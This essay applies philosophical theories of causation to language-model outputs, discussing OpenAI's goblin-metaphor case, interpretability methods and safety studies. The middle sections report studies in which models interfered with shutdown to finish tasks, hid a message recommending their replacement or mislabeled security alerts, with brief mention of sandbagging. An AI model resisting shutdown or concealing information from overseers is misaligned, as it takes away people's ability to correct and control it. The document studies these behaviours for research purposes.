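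In another experiment, students had to explain why a woman's garden was thriving while some of her neighbors' plants had shriveled. They mentioned sunlight more often when the question came from an alien who knew little about plants (26%) than when it came from the woman's mother (5%). But when they had to classify the factors, only about 20% called sunlight a cause, whoever was asking, while 90% called watering one. An incident report may likewise need to explain to an outsider what the weights do without naming them as the cause.

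The percentages may be somewhat inflated, because before answering, the students read an example in which a boy pushes a girl and she falls, with the push labeled the cause and gravity a condition. Cheng and Novick point out that the example fits all the rival theories equally well, so it couldn't have favored theirs, but it could still have taught students to call a constant factor a condition. The experiments also show only how people use the word "cause". They don't establish that a constant factor has no part in explaining a difference.

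### How constant weights can explain differing answers

Ward argues that a factor that did not vary can still affect whether another factor makes a difference. In 2015, people disagreed online about a photograph of a striped dress, which some saw as blue and black and others as white and gold. They were all looking at the same photograph, so its colors were not an actual difference-maker among them. But those colors fall mostly between blue and yellow, much as natural daylight does, and when experimenters shifted them away from that range, the disagreement almost disappeared. Something about the photograph allowed people's different assumptions about the lighting to affect what they saw.

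Ward proposes a different test, under which X is a cause of variation in Y if some intervention on X would reduce the variance of Y while factors outside X's path to Y kept their actual distribution. A constant factor can pass this test. Suppose that all the shop's conversations retrieve the outdated page and half of them have the firm prompt. On the new version, the two groups' error rates are 0.3 and 0.9, with a variance of 0.09. On the old version, the rates would be 0.2 and 0.3, with a variance of 0.0025. By Ward's test, the new weights are therefore a cause of the differences among these customers, although every customer had them.

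This doesn't refute Waters, who asked why scientists single out some of the relevant factors. As Ward notes, he could accept that potential difference-makers help to explain variation and still give actual ones priority. Weights that were the same for every user can still be part of the explanation. They can't distinguish one user from another, but a developer might still be able to remove the differences between users' outputs by changing the weights.

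### Why OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) describes a real case in which the answer depends on the population. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models often put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After that version launched, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. These metaphors became still more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated which users were getting them.

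ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model. One option, "Nerdy", added a system prompt that told the model to be an unapologetically nerdy mentor and to use playful language to undercut pretension. It accounted for only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing the share of mentions by the share of responses shows how frequent mentions were compared with the average response:

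with the Nerdy prompt: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7

without it: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342

ratio: 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with the prompt as without it. Users chose the setting themselves, so this ratio doesn't isolate the prompt's effect. People who want a nerdy assistant may also ask more questions about fantasy games and write "goblin" in their own messages. Measuring the prompt's effect would require sending the same messages with and without it.

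Some of the gap surely came from the prompt, however. OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March and attributes a drop in GPT-5.4 Thinking's creature mentions to its removal. Users of that version all had the same weights, so the weights can't explain differences among them, and the prompt is the obvious candidate.

OpenAI nevertheless traced the root cause to a training reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the Nerdy reward tended to score answers containing either word higher.

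That figure counts datasets, so it doesn't show how much higher the scores were or how many goblins the reward caused. Perhaps the answers with goblins were also more playful in other ways, and that playfulness raised their scores. Even so, the reward could have spread the habit, because training on a highly rated answer reinforces the words that happen to be in it.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, which leaves the goblins in other conversations unexplained. OpenAI therefore tracked goblin mentions during training, both with the prompt and without it, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. Suppose mentions went from 78 to 156 per 10,000 answers with the prompt, and from 1 to 2 without it. Since the prompt makes mentions 78 times as frequent both before and after the training, it can't explain why they doubled, and the training can't explain the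 ratio of 78. But the training also widens the gap between the two groups, from 77 mentions per 10,000 answers to 154, so by Ward's test it is also a cause of the differences between users.

OpenAI attributes the spread to a feedback loop. The reward favored some playful answers that contained the words, so the model used them more often. Some of the model's answers then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given text, and this made it use the words even more. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also showed that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were justified.

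GPT-5.5 provides the clearest evidence that the prompt was not the only cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy conversations from the comparison. Neither set of conversations included the Nerdy prompt, so the prompt can't explain the increase. The comparison uses ordinary traffic from different periods, which is weaker evidence than running the same inputs on both versions, because users' questions may have changed. But OpenAI's employees also noticed the habit as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex.

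The Nerdy prompt explains why the goblins appeared for these users, and the reward explains why they appeared more often than before. Both explanations can be correct. Someone who knew only about the prompt would have expected the goblins to disappear when the Nerdy setting was removed, but GPT-5.5 still produced them.

The evidence for the reward is good but indirect. It comes from the reward's scores, the parallel growth during training and the contents of the fine-tuning data. It doesn't include a comparison with a model trained without the reward. OpenAI writes only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training, and that many small incentives shape a model's behavior. Under Waters's conditions, the reward is an actual difference-maker between two versions only if it differed in their training. If GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both had it to the same degree, the further increase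 came from something else, perhaps more creature examples in the reused data. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so if later models stop mentioning goblins, that alone won't show how much each change contributed.

### A repair that was not the cause

Those changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI instead added an instruction to Codex's developer prompt. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* found that it appears twice in the system prompt OpenAI had published. The instruction forbids the model to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creature unless the user's question clearly calls for it.

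If the instruction works, the system prompt is causally relevant to the habit, since adding a line to it changes the output. But this doesn't mean the prompt caused the habit in the first place. Before OpenAI wrote the line, every prompt lacked it, so its absence can't explain why some users saw more goblins than others or why newer versions produced more of them. The missing line was only a potential difference-maker.

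The instruction doesn't change the weights, so a business that builds on GPT-5.5 with its own system prompt gets the tendency without the instruction that suppresses it. Gizmodo describes chat logs that Barron Roth, a Google employee, posted from agents running GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw, a separate program. At least one agent had used the word "goblin" several times in a single day. Nick Pash, who works on Codex at OpenAI, told Roth that this was one of the reasons for the instruction. OpenAI could sensibly fix the system prompt because it was the quickest part to change, but a team that then recorded "system prompt" as the cause would have no reason to look at the training reward.

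OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the goblin-suppressing instructions. A user can perform the intervention that the Nerdy statistics lacked by giving Codex the same task several times with the instructions and several times without them. Once some people use the command and others don't, the instructions become an actual difference-maker among Codex users, even though they played no part in starting the habit.

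### Who chooses the population

A single wrong answer contains no variation, so Waters's account can't be applied to it without other cases for comparison. Weber raises this objection in biology, where people credit DNA with a special role even when a cell makes just one protein. Ulrich Stegmann pointed to a real example, an experiment by Matthaei and Nirenberg that helped crack the genetic code, in which the researchers gave a cell extract artificial RNA made of a single repeated unit. The RNA sequence didn't vary, yet it seems natural to describe its role the same way as if it had. Weber adds the example of red blood cell precursors, which make only hemoglobin.

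Baxter (2019), in *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate*, defends Waters on this point. Baxter argues that the relevant population can be the wider natural population that the experiment represents, in which the sequences do vary, rather than the one in the test tube. An investigator with one bad answer can likewise compare it with last week's other conversations, with the same input on the old version, or with reruns. Each comparison can pick out a different factor, so the conclusion depends heavily on who chooses the comparison.

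Northcott builds his objection on this choice. He agrees that researchers may sometimes be right to focus on genes, and that the facts determine which factors are actual difference-makers once somebody has specified a population and a difference within it. Waters had foreseen the complaint that people's interests determine the population, and answered that interests only settle which effect to explain, and that the causes of that effect are then a matter of fact.

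Northcott replies that choosing a population helps settle the cause as well as the effect. Some of the fruit flies had one variant of the gene and some had another, but none lacked the necessary protein. Choosing those flies therefore includes the gene's alternatives in the comparison and excludes the protein's. On a theory like Woodward's, a cause is always a cause relative to some alternative, so the gene comes out ahead of the protein partly because the investigator's choice of flies restricted the alternatives.

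This matters in a dispute over blame because each side can propose a study that rules out its own component and could still report only true findings. The company that supplied the shop's model can propose studying last week's conversations, which all ran on one version, so its weights can't be an actual difference-maker in that study. The web team can propose comparing the weeks before and after the upgrade, when its outdated page stayed the same, so the page can't be an actual difference-maker in that comparison.

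The best reply gives up the claim that the distinction is wholly independent of people's interests, and keeps the rest. *Causal selection in context* attributes to the philosopher Lauren Ross a view that supports this reply, that once the aim is fixed, the facts determine which factor to cite. With a bad output, the aim usually fixes the population too, because the question people ask tends to contain a comparison. A customer who got the right answer in March and the wrong one in May wants to know what changed, which a study of May alone can't show. OpenAI's staff wanted to know why goblins were becoming more common from one release to the next, so finding out which GPT-5.4 users saw the most would not have answered their question. The supplier and the web team can still choose whichever population suits them, but if they have to state it, others can check whether it matches the question.

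Northcott could accept nearly all of this, since he claims only that interests play a part in the choice of cause. The reply helps less when an investigator can't get the population needed to answer the question. If the provider has retired the old version and nobody saved enough of its answers, the shop has only conversations from the new one, and comparing those can't show the effect of the upgrade. The shop should then report that nobody tested the weights, which is different from finding that they weren't the cause.

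## Specific causes and stable causes

Often more than one factor varied. If the shop changed its returns page and its model version in the same week, both may be actual difference-makers for that week's wrong answers, and the shop needs another way to choose between them. Waters faced the same problem in biology. In plant and animal cells, several things that vary affect which RNA molecule a cell makes, so DNA is only one of the actual difference-makers. *Causal selection in context* explains that Waters still singled out DNA because many different changes to its sequence each produce their own change in the RNA.

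Philosophers call this property specificity. In 2010 Woodward discussed it together with stability and proportionality. A factor that has a lot of one of these properties may have little of another.

### The dial and the switch

A radio's on-off switch determines only whether there is sound, while its tuning dial has many positions, most of which bring in a different program. The dial is therefore the more specific cause of what the radio plays. Woodward's definition, which appears in Weber's *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* (2016), requires a specific cause to have many possible states. Each state should lead to one state of the effect, few should lead to the same one, and most states of the effect should be reachable by setting the cause.

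The shop's returns page is a specific cause of the number of days in the answer, because the page can list 14, 30 or 47 days and the assistant will usually repeat the figure. The instruction to answer firmly is either present or absent, and it has no influence on which number the assistant gives. How specific a cause is therefore depends on which feature of the answer someone wants to explain. A prompt can be a specific cause of tone, for example, because its instructions can range from blunt to apologetic.

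Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to measure specificity in *Measuring Causal Specificity*. They start from the uncertainty about an effect E, which has a size called its entropy, H(E) = −Σ p(e) log₂ p(e), where the sum runs over the possible effects. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. The specificity of a cause C for E is then

H(E) − H(E | do(C))

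where the second term is the average uncertainty that remains about E after somebody has set C to a known value.

Suppose the page gives 14, 30, 60 or 90 days equally often, and the assistant always repeats it. Reading the page removes all uncertainty about the answer, which was two bits, so the page's specificity is two bits. If the assistant instead ignored the page half the time and picked one of the four numbers at random, the page's specificity would drop to 0.45 bits. The firm instruction has zero specificity for the number of days, and could have at most one bit for whether the assistant adds a warning.

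These results also depend on how often the cause takes each of its values. If 97% of pages say 30 days and each of the other three figures appears on 1%, the page's specificity is only 0.24 bits, even if the assistant always gives the figure on the page. Griffiths and colleagues show that specificity isn't well defined without these probabilities.

Weber discusses one of their examples, a fruit-fly gene whose RNA the cell can cut and rejoin in 38,016 ways, each of which can produce a different protein. Among the neurons of a fly's brain, the cutting mechanism gets a specificity of 15.2 bits and the DNA gets zero, because it is the same in every neuron. Weber objects that figures based on actual variation change too much from one population to the next. Counting every physically possible value is no better, because it includes changes that would never happen in a living thing. He would count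 only the values that natural processes could produce with a reasonable probability and that leave the rest of the organism working normally.

The weights are an extreme case of this problem. They don't vary across one week's conversations on a single version, so their specificity is zero. Across all conceivable weights, they could produce practically any text, and no prompt could have a higher specificity. It would be fairer to compare only the weights that a developer might really have released, but nobody has a list of them. Baxter points out that, in general, people can't use a specificity figure to settle a dispute about causes until they agree which variation counts. Engineers can still use the measure to compare one page or prompt line with another, because the realistic alternatives are easy to list.

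### Causes that hold under other conditions

In *Coherent Causal Control*, Weber describes stability as the range of conditions under which a causal dependency holds. Suppose the shop's prompt says that boots have a 45-day return period. That line determines the assistant's answer down to the exact number, but only at this shop and for questions about boots. Suppose also that training has left the model with a tendency to give a single firm figure when its documents disagree. This tendency doesn't determine which figure the model gives, but it may appear at thousands of businesses with entirely different prompts. The prompt line is the more specific cause of what a customer hears, and the tendency is probably the more stable one.

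The weights are not always the stable cause of an output, so a claim about stability has to name the conditions that change. An instruction to answer in French is stable across changes of weights, since it will probably work on most current models. A verbal habit of one version can persist across different prompts but vanish in the next version. OpenAI's models, for instance, kept mentioning goblins after the Nerdy prompt was gone, which is a reason to regard something in the training as the more stable cause across prompts.

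Stability has little value by itself. The data center's electricity supply is a cause of every answer the assistant gives, whatever the prompt or model version, but it doesn't explain why the assistant gave a particular answer about boots. Someone correcting a single figure wants a specific cause, because editing it changes little besides that figure, while someone predicting how the model will behave for the next business needs a stable one.

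Weber thinks the usual list of causal properties omits coherent control, in which one cause produces many changes that fit together. Insulin, for example, makes organs take up sugar and the liver store it, and slows the breakdown of fat. He compares this to the drive modes of luxury cars, which adjust several settings at once. A persona instruction seems to work the same way, since one line can change a model's vocabulary, jokes and level of detail together. An investigator who measured only how often a single word appeared would miss most of its effect.

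### A description of the right size

A pigeon named Sophie, trained to peck at red targets and nothing else, sees a scarlet target and pecks. The philosopher Stephen Yablo, who introduced the idea of proportionality in 1992, compared the claim that the target's red color caused the peck with the claim that its scarlet color did. *Proportionality* (2021) explains that "scarlet" is too specific because it leaves out that Sophie would have pecked at other shades of red. A proportional cause includes all the detail that matters to the effect and no more.

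Yablo went further and held that the claim about scarlet is false, which seems too strong. Replacing the scarlet target with a green one would have prevented the peck, but replacing it with a crimson one wouldn't have. The claim about scarlet doesn't specify the alternative, whereas "red" makes it plain that the alternative is a color other than red.

A description of what caused a model's output can be too specific or too general. A complete list of the model's billions of weights is too specific, since countless slightly different lists would have given the same answer. "The weights" is too general, since it fits every output the model has ever produced. "A reward for this style" may be about right, because many different sets of weights trained with that reward would show the style, and training without the reward might not produce it. Only an experiment could confirm that the style depends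 on the reward.

In *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, Franklin-Hall (2016) objects that criteria of this kind don't reliably find the right level, because they select explanations that are either too detailed or so general that they are almost vacuous. "Whatever in its training made the model fond of goblins" is an example of the second fault, since it matches the effect perfectly but is not useful. A practical safeguard is to accept only descriptions of something that a person could find and change independently of the output, such as a particular reward, dataset or line of text.

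### Why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems, reported that some models interfered with a shutdown so they could finish a set of math problems. One possible explanation was that the models had a drive to survive. To find the cause of this behavior, Google DeepMind researchers ran a similar test on the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, described in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025).

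The model had to keep requesting math problems and submit all its answers at the end. With the third problem came a notice that the next request would shut down the machine, so a model that obeyed would never get to submit anything. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model made that next request immediately. They ran each version 1,000 times:

| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied at once |
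|---|---|
| No warning in advance | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown notice may come and the model must comply | 84% |
| Statement that allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same statement, plus news that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

Google DeepMind named ambiguous instructions as the cause. The weights were the same in every row, and a jump from 7% to 84% is far too large to be chance, so something in the instructions or the situation must have caused the differences. The last row supports this explanation, because removing the conflict between the two tasks had the same result as stating which one took priority. The wording that worked on Gemini, the model it was designed for, also produced full compliance from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each.

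Not all of the 93% of runs that failed the first version were sabotage. A run also counted as a failure if the model looked around briefly before complying, and in many runs the model tried to submit its answers early or save them. The successful rewrite put shutdown first, but it also told the model to keep requesting problems, because in some runs the model had stopped acting, believing that this was how to accept the shutdown. That second change may account for part of the rise from 84% to 100%. Even with zero failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%.

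A more serious gap is that the researchers added the threat of replacement only to the clearest instruction, which had already brought compliance to 100%. They reported no runs that combined the threat with the vaguer warning. As with o3's sandbagging, a threat might matter only when the instructions are ambiguous.

### Other wordings and other models

Palisade's larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), covered 13 models in more than 100,000 trials. The researchers report that some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials, despite an explicit instruction not to. The models differed substantially, and the strength, clarity and position of the instruction also mattered. Models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's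 message. This surprised the researchers, and it is the opposite of what OpenAI's ranking of instructions would suggest.

The two groups disagree less than these numbers suggest. Schlatter and colleagues attribute the resistance to unfinished tasks, as their paper's title indicates, and DeepMind's explanation is similar. DeepMind also tried Palisade's clarified instructions in its own test and found them less effective than the ones it had written, so at least some of the gap comes from wording. The effect of clarifying an instruction evidently isn't very stable under rephrasing, even when both versions look clear to a person. DeepMind tried its best wording on only three models, too few to show that it would work on the others.

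Ambiguous instructions are a good explanation for why Gemini resisted in one version of the test and complied in another. But they can't explain why one model resists more than another when both receive the same instructions. That difference probably comes mostly from the models' weights.

### Whether the tendency was still there

A commenter on DeepMind's write-up objected that a tendency may remain even when an instruction overrides it, just as a smoker who obeys a no-smoking sign may still want a cigarette. On this view, the model recognized that avoiding shutdown would help it finish its task, as theorists expect of a system with almost any goal, but gave more weight to an explicit instruction. Developers could write such an instruction for shutdown, but the commenter doubted that they could write one for every harmful shortcut a model might discover.

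One of the DeepMind researchers replied by distinguishing two kinds of resistance. A model may resist because a shutdown would prevent it from finishing a particular task. Or training may have given it a general tendency to preserve itself, whatever it is doing. The researcher thought the first kind was enough to explain all the results, so the test no longer counted as evidence for the second kind, though it didn't rule the second kind out. A later reply in the exchange added that the distinction matters for safety, because a line in the system prompt that puts shutdown first may be enough to control a goal that comes from the prompt, but might fail against a goal that the model carries from one conversation to the next.

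The commenter answered that the danger doesn't require a lasting goal. If each new task leads the model through the same reasoning, the behavior will recur, even though the goal comes from a different prompt each time.

They disagreed about what is stable. The goal of finishing these math problems came from the prompt and disappears with it. The step from having a task to avoiding shutdown depends on the weights, and it may recur across many tasks. All three models complied once they had submitted their answers, which is evidence against a tendency to resist regardless of the task, but not against the tendency the commenter described, which would also lead to compliance at that point. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the commenter's objection, but "survival drive" is too broad a term for the remaining tendency, which is better described as "protects whatever task it has".

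Another commenter questioned whether the instructions had been ambiguous, since a student told to let someone take the pen during a quiz wouldn't normally hide it. One of the researchers instead compared the model to an escape room player who is told that taking the key will end the game and suspects that this is part of the puzzle. In 89% of the failed runs with an advance warning, the model's written reasoning raised the possibility that the notice was part of the real challenge. Gemini itself classified the reasoning, and people checked a sample. If the written reasoning reflects why the model acted as it did, "the model mistook the notice for a puzzle" may describe the cause more accurately than "the instructions were ambiguous".

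### The UK study of 12 factors

Both shutdown studies used one kind of situation, so they can't show how widely their findings hold. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for causes of bad behavior across 11 test settings. In one setting, an assistant that prioritizes workplace messages for a chief executive could hold back a message recommending that the company stop using the AI. In another, a spam filter could wrongly mark an AI-related security alert as spam.

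The researchers varied 12 factors in these settings, choosing the value of each one independently and at random. They called six of them strategic, because these changed whether misbehavior would serve the model's goals. Examples are a threat to replace the model, a conflict between its goals and people's, and a sign that someone would review its actions. The non-strategic factors included the date, irrelevant filler text, and an instruction to avoid actions that people would disapprove of. The study covered 23 models and more than 600,000 runs, and the researchers registered their plan in advance. They then fitted the formula

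odds of misbehavior = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

where b is a baseline and each c is the effect of one factor's value. The odds are the chance that the model misbehaves divided by the chance that it doesn't. Doubling the odds takes a rate from about 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50%, or from 96% to 98%.

According to AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, strategic factors accounted for roughly half of the changes in behavior, ranging from about 30% to 70% across models. The strongest were an explicit goal and a conflict of goals, which each multiplied the odds by roughly 1.5. Among the non-strategic factors, instructions against disapproved actions and instructions about whether to act independently or consult people had the largest effects. More capable models weren't more strategic overall, though some evidence suggests they were more sensitive to goal conflict.

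AISI acknowledges that the even split is somewhat arbitrary, since a different set of factors could have produced a different split. All 12 factors belong to the model's input, so the split doesn't separate the weights from the context. The explicit goal, for example, counts as strategic but is a line in the system prompt. The weights affect the baseline and how strongly a model responds to each factor.

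On the same scale, DeepMind's advance warning multiplied Gemini's odds of complying by about 70. That warning addressed one behavior in one setting, whereas the factor of 1.5 is an average over 11 settings and several models, so the smaller number may be a better guide to an untested setting. But in their pooled analyses, Järviniemi and colleagues fitted a single effect for each factor across all models and settings. They assumed there that each effect was stable and didn't test whether it was, so the average could hide effects in opposite directions.

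The study also guarded against a bias that can make a factor look more important than it is. The first versions of the tests typically produced no misbehavior, so the researchers adjusted the settings to produce some. If someone adjusts a setting that contains a threat until a model misbehaves, and then removes the threat, the misbehavior will probably decline even if the threat had no effect, because the person stopped at a version in which misbehavior happened to be frequent. To avoid this, Järviniemi and colleagues judged their adjustments on random combinations of factors and on randomly chosen models.

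AISI considers the results partial evidence that some earlier alarming cases involved real misalignment. The paper avoids calling the behavior "misaligned" because other explanations often remain possible. For example, a goal conflict might make a model delete a message more often just by drawing its attention to that option.

Even when a model's behavior clearly changes, it can also be unclear how to describe the tendency behind it. If a newly trained model interferes with shutdowns less often, the training may have weakened its tendency to preserve itself, or its tendency to interfere with any process that people have set up. These descriptions lead to different predictions when a threat to the model doesn't look like a shutdown. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest varying whether interference could change the outcome, which tests self-preservation more directly.

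### When training builds an instruction into the weights

Someone could object that the line between the prompt and the weights is arbitrary. In context distillation, developers run a model with an instruction in its prompt, collect the answers, and train the model to give similar answers without the instruction. If this works perfectly, a rule to answer firmly can move from the shop's prompt on Monday to the weights on Tuesday without customers noticing. It then seems odd to give the cause a different name just because the rule has moved.

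For some purposes, an explanation doesn't need to say whether a rule is in the weights, the system prompt or the retrieved context. If a customer asks why the assistant sounds so sure of itself, "it follows a rule to answer firmly" is specific enough. The rule's location is an unnecessary detail here, like the exact shade of Sophie's target.

For other purposes, it matters whether the firmness comes from the prompt or the weights, because different changes reduce it. An investigator with access to both versions can test this. On Monday, deleting the instruction makes the assistant less firm, and going back to last week's weights changes nothing. On Tuesday, there is no instruction to delete, and going back to last week's weights removes the firmness.

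Moving the rule from the prompt to the weights also makes its influence more stable across prompts, because it then reaches every business that uses this version of the model instead of just one. The rule becomes harder to adjust as well. Changing "firmly" to "firmly, except about dates" takes a minute in a prompt, but changing a trained rule may need another round of training.

The rule also becomes harder to undo. Weber mentions Ross and Woodward's distinction between causes whose effects disappear when the cause is reversed and causes whose effects remain. Deleting a line from the prompt usually restores the earlier behavior in the next conversation, but deleting an example from the training data after training has finished doesn't change the model.

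In practice the copy may be imperfect, because the training answers cover only some of the questions customers will ask. The model may also respond differently to instructions that conflict with the rule once the rule is in the weights. In the discussion of DeepMind's experiments, a commenter suggested replacing the prompted math task with a goal the model had acquired through fine-tuning. One of the researchers predicted stronger resistance to shutdown in that case. A direct test would give one model the goal in its prompt and another the same goal through training, then compare how often each complied.

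Monday's prompt is also part of the history of Tuesday's behavior, because the new weights were trained on answers the model gave under that prompt. An investigator tracing where the rule came from should therefore name the prompt, but editing it on Tuesday will no longer stop the behavior. That requires changing the weights or adding an instruction that counteracts them.

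## Evidence from inside the model and from its own reports

The tests described so far involve changing the prompt, the page or the model version and looking at the output. When the returns page and the weights both contain the 60-day figure, these tests can't show whether the model copied the number from the page, recalled it from its weights, or did both. Anyone who can run the model on their own computers can also examine the calculations between input and output.

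Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations or hidden states, for every token. The activations change with the input, while the weights stay the same. Attention heads, small units within each layer, carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so a model needs them to copy "60" from a page. Each layer adds its results to a running total, and the final total determines the scores of the possible next tokens. The weights, the prompt and the documents all affect the output through the activations, so the activations are not a separate candidate cause.

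### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether one of these steps matters by replacing its activation with one from a different run:

1. Run the model on the original input, which contains the old page, and note the probability of "60".
2. Run it on a second input that differs in one respect, such as a page that says 47 days, and save the activations.
3. Run the original input again, but overwrite the activation of one component with the saved value. The rest of the model continues from there as usual.
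4. Measure how much the probability of "60" has fallen and that of "47" has risen.
5. Undo the change and repeat with the next component.

If replacing one attention head's activation with its activation on a second input changes the answer from 60 to 47, that head carries the figure from the page. The choice of second input matters, because we would learn nothing about the number from a page that differed only in layout.

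As Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution*, testing a model's components one at a time takes a lot of compute because each needs its own run. Components may also work in combination, so a complete account would have to test every set of them. For a small model with 384 attention heads, that would take more than 10¹¹⁵ runs.

Patching can also hold a step at its actual value while something else changes. Halpern's definition of actual cause calls for exactly this, and it could separate preemption from overdetermination. Suppose somebody knew which components copy from the page and which recall the shop's policy. They could silence copying by giving its components the activations from a run whose page has no return period, and silence recall with activations from a question about a shop the model has never heard of. The results would depend on what produced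 the original answer:

| Test on an answer of 60 | Copying and recall both at work | Only copying at work | Only recall at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the page and let the model adjust | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Silence copying, hold recall as it was | 60 | Answer changes | 60 |
| Silence recall, hold copying as it was | 60 | 60 | Answer changes |

The first row is the ordinary removal test. Only the other two rows tell the three cases apart.

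Real cases may be less clear because components can add different amounts to a token's score. Suppose "60" would score 2 points below "30" without copying or recall, and that copying adds 5 points to its score and recall adds 4. If these are the only two candidates, "60" has a probability of 99.9% with both, 95% with copying alone, 88% with recall alone and 12% with neither. The output is overdetermined because either copying or recall alone would probably produce "60". If recall adds only 1 point, it still contributes to the score but would produce "60" by itself only 27% of the time, so the case fits neither category well.

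Being able to read a piece of information from a model's activations doesn't show that the model used it in its answer. Researchers who want to locate copying and recall inside the model also need examples whose source they already know. They often use examples in which the document contradicts what is stored in the weights, so they can tell from the answer which source the model used. A method developed on these conflicts may not work when the two sources agree, as they do in the shop example.

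### Early work on competing facts

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) tested models on 62,992 prompts that contradicted facts from their training data. A prompt might state "The capital of Poland is London" and then ask for Poland's capital, so that "London" had to come from the prompt and "Warsaw" from the weights. Models gave the answer from their weights more often when the country was common in the training data. Larger models also did this more often than smaller ones, though the largest tested had only 2.8 billion weights.

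They then looked for the heads responsible in Pythia-1.4b, a small open model. For each head, they calculated how much its output raised the score of the remembered city relative to that of the city in the prompt. They chose one head that favored the remembered city and multiplied its output by −0.7. This raised the share of answers that gave the city in the prompt from 26% to 86.2% and lowered the share that gave the true capital from 43% to 4%.

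This experiment intervenes on the head, so it shows more than that the head's output contains the word "Warsaw". But multiplying by zero would have removed the head's contribution. Multiplying by a negative number makes the head work against the answers it normally supports, so the result probably exaggerates how much the head usually matters. The effect also didn't carry over to a wider range of facts, where the same change made both kinds of answer rarer and invalid answers more common, perhaps because this head deals mainly with geography.

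*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) described recall and copying as rival mechanisms and found traces of their competition across many components. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main findings on GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B, but found that attention heads were much less specialized in Llama 3.1 8B.

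*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) identified four separate mechanisms behind recall, whose contributions add up. Some heads respond to the subject of the question, some to the kind of fact it asks for, and some to both. Yu and colleagues also found that scaling a second head had similar results to scaling the first. Turning off one recall head therefore doesn't stop recall, and an investigator who tests heads one at a time faces the same redundancy inside the model as between the retrieved text and the weights.

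### A probe for the source of a name

Some researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's hidden states as input, instead of looking for individual attention heads. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained one to predict whether a name in the model's answer came from the context or the weights. They objected that earlier probes, which were trained on conflicts between the two, may learn how a model resolves a conflict instead of where its answer came from.

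In each of their examples, the answer can come from only one source. They took passages from Wikipedia and tested in three ways whether a model could supply a name from the passage without seeing it there. If the model knew the name, they removed every mention of it, so the model had to recall it. If the model didn't know the name, they left it in, so the model had to copy it. Each passage ended with a cue such as "The king is called", and they recorded the hidden states as the model completed it. This gave them between 24,000 and 27,000 examples each for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

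Their main probe takes a weighted average of the hidden states h from all layers and turns it into a probability that the model used recall:

p = σ(w · h̄ + b), where h̄ = Σ αₗhₗ

Here αₗ is the importance of layer l, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training determines α, w and b.

On new Wikipedia examples, the best probes scored up to 0.96 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives both classes equal weight. Classifiers given only the passage text scored 0.65 to 0.67. The main probe also identified the source in 92% to nearly 100% of cases on two standard question sets, one where the answer was always in the passage and one with no passage to copy from.

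In all of these examples, the name appears in the input when the correct label is "context" and is absent when the label is "weights". The probe could therefore have learned only to detect whether the answer is in the input, not whether the model took it from there. Brink and colleagues tested this with passages that contained the right answer in an unrelated setting, paired with questions the model could answer from memory. The main probe's accuracy fell to 72%, and a more complex probe scored only 54%, close to guessing. Even these labels are uncertain, because nobody checked that the passages were irrelevant.

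The most interesting result for the shop is that the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the context when the model could have answered from either its weights or the context. Brink and colleagues conclude that models overwhelmingly prefer the context when both sources are enough. They may be right, but nobody knows the true source of these answers, and a probe that only detected whether the passage contained the answer would give much the same figure. The result does show that the probe isn't simply detecting whether the weights hold the fact, since they held it in every case.

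The probe also did worse when its training examples differed from the test. On a set of conflicts, its scores fell from about 0.92 to between 0.77 and 0.81, still higher than those of an earlier probe trained on conflicts. It did especially badly on facts about companies and their products. A return period would be even harder, because the training examples excluded numbers and quantities.

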